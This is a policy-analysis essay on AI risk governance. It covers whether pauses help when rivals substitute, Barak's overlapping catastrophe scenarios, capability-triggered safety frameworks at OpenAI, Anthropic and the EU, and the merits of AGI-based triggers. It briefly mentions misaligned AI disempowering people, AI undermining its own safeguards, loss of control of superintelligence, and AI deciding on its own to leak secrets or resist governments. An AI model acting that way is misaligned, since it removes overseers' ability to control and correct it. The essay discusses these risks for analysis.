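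A rival can also replace a company that stops building a dangerous system. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Suppose the leading company's next system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the company stops, there is an 80% chance that a rival builds a similar system, with a 15% chance of catastrophe. The pause then raises the risk from 10% to 12%. If the rival were as careful as the leader, the pause would lower the risk to 8%.

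This argument is convenient for a company that wants to continue, and every developer can say the same about the others. But a pause does much more good when no competitor would take the company's place, and Anthropic accepts a limit on the argument in that case. It promises to delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The delay would last until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

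A rule that applied to every developer would also remove the substitute. OpenAI called for shared standards in November 2026 and pointed out that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

### When closing one route widens another

Barak asks readers to imagine that the transition to AGI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and to work out how it happened. He describes five overlapping families of scenarios:

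- People misuse AI for cyberattacks or for biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear attacks.
- Misaligned AI disempowers people or causes mass harm.
- A few people gain control of a country that is now democratic, through extreme wealth or by using AI to make its government authoritarian.
- Authoritarian countries gain control or great influence over democratic ones.
- Many smaller harms combine into a "hot mess".

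Restricting the best AI models to governments and trusted companies might make misuse less likely. It could also help a small group dominate everyone else, because legislators, courts and journalists would lack equally good tools to monitor it. If, for illustration, a restriction lowers misuse risk from 4% to 2% but raises a separate risk of concentrated power from 2% to 3%, the total falls from 6% to 5%. An analyst who modelled only misuse would think the restriction reduced risk by twice as much as it did. If the second risk rose to 5% instead, the total would rise to 7%.

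One of Barak's scenarios shows how this could happen. Terrorists use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the American government panics and stops the general release of new models. The strongest systems are then used only for AI research inside the laboratories and for national security. China starts a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. Listing misuse and war as unrelated routes would leave out this connection.

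He takes a middle position. For cybersecurity, he would put at least as much effort into helping defenders as into blocking attackers, because he expects AI to help defenders more in the end. He is less sure about biology. To prevent abuses of power, he wants oversight bodies, the press and ordinary citizens to have strong AI, and he wants laws that limit its use for surveillance. He doesn't want AI systems to decide for themselves when to leak secrets or resist a government.

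He also recommends more work on alignment, stronger defences across society and a wide distribution of AI's economic benefits. He thinks companies should keep releasing their best models to the public with strong safeguards and monitoring, and that restrictions should target specific, measurable risks. A verified pause should be among the options, in his view, mainly to let safety research catch up, but he warns that it might entrench the leading companies or encourage countries to race up to whatever limit it set. He thinks AI will more likely than not turn out well.

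Barak gives no probabilities for the separate scenarios, so his essay can't show whether a restriction would do more harm than good. Some of the bad outcomes he describes would not be existential catastrophes. Someone concerned only with permanent losses might accept more inequality to prevent an engineered pandemic, unless they thought the inequality could become permanent too. Barak works for a company that benefits from wide access, though he says the opinions are his own. The main strength of his essay is that he considers how each safeguard would affect the other routes.

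### Rules triggered by particular capabilities

Barak prefers narrow restrictions, which fits rules that take effect when a model can do something specific and dangerous. The main company frameworks already work this way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic has four thresholds. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a broader test.

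| Rule | Trigger | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A model significantly increases an existing danger in one of the three areas | Stronger security during development, and safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | A model creates a new kind of danger in one of those areas | Safeguards during development, and a halt until the company has specified them |
| Anthropic | A model could help make known or novel chemical or biological weapons, commit sabotage in a sensitive position, or automate research | Safeguards and risk reports matched to the danger |
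| EU, systemic risk | A general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations | Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity |

None of these triggers requires AGI. The thresholds for automating AI research come closest. Anthropic's applies if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped double the pace of progress. A system might meet that threshold and still be poor at many other jobs.

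OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how such a trigger works. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and used them to run commands on the computer running the browser. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It released the model on 3 September with safeguards that didn't depend on anyone agreeing that it was AGI.

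Anthropic sets separate thresholds for two weapons dangers that a single AGI label would combine. The lower threshold covers AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The higher one covers AI that could replace one of the world's few hundred or so specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold. Anthropic's policy calls for protections against the lower-threshold danger whether or not a model crosses the higher threshold.

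Companies still decide for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold and done enough about it. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a second Critical model in October, at half the price of the model it replaced. The Critical threshold starts with a halt in development, yet OpenAI made this general release eight weeks after first using the threshold. The safeguards may be good enough to justify this, but outsiders have limited means of checking.

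The rules can change too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new OpenAI framework was coming, though Help Net Security was still citing the April 2025 version in late October. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Company frameworks have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

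The EU's trigger is the computing power used to train a model, so it can apply before anyone has identified a particular danger. Regulators can check computing power more easily than they can settle an argument about AGI, but it measures a model's scale rather than its danger. A small model trained for virology could be dangerous and still fall well below the threshold. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't pose one. Providers' duties for models with systemic risk are separate from the rules for high-risk AI that the EU has postponed.

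### The case for an AGI trigger

A list of dangerous capabilities can omit threats. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, objects that OpenAI's framework covers only specific, measurable ones. OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if it finds that the capability could cause severe harm that is plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Gradual disempowerment would be hard to fit into such a list, since no single capability causes it. OpenAI does study some less developed threats, including AI that undermines its own safeguards, but a list of named triggers still has the same weakness as a list of routes to catastrophe with no "other" category.

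The largest risks may also come from general ability. Morris and colleagues expected most worries about existential risk to emerge only at high levels of AGI. People might lose control of a very capable system even if it did none of the tasks on a forbidden list. In its November proposal, OpenAI warns that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." It therefore recommends limiting how far superintelligence may exceed people, and says the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

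A bill by US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. If the danger begins at that level, such a ban could prevent it without restricting weaker systems that help doctors or programmers.

### Why it might come too late

A rule that takes effect only when AGI arrives does nothing about the risk in futures where it never does. On the illustrative figures in the first table, even a rule that removed all risk after arrival would leave 44% of the total risk for someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving, but only 1% for someone who gives it a 95% chance. The people who most doubt that AGI will arrive therefore have the most reason to want other triggers as well. Even if AGI does arrive, the rule would do nothing to prevent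 a catastrophe before then.

People could also argue for years about whether AGI had arrived, as the dispute over Astra suggests. If AGI status brought expensive duties, a developer would have a strong reason to deny that its system was AGI. A two-year dispute would leave any danger in those years uncontrolled.

A superintelligence trigger has the same problem unless it uses a measure that others can check. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare across laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the perplexity values OpenAI publishes, because they come from its internal code. OpenAI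 wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor a model, which seems more relevant to losing control than how well the model predicts text.

Other triggers don't depend on whether a model is generally intelligent. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* reports that Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build a more capable successor. That rule would depend on how a company uses a model. An earlier Anthropic draft would have blocked models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. A danger can meet that test and be far from existential, so governments could justify acting on it without settling the estimates of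 existential risk.

Capability triggers can also lead to long disputes, since nobody can test everything a model might do. OpenAI partly avoided this with Astra by acting when it could no longer rule out the Critical level, more than three weeks before it confirmed the designation. Lawmakers could likewise write an AGI rule that applied to any leading system unless its developer showed that it fell below the definition. Developers would then gain less from prolonging a dispute, though the rule would cover some systems that turned out to be harmless.
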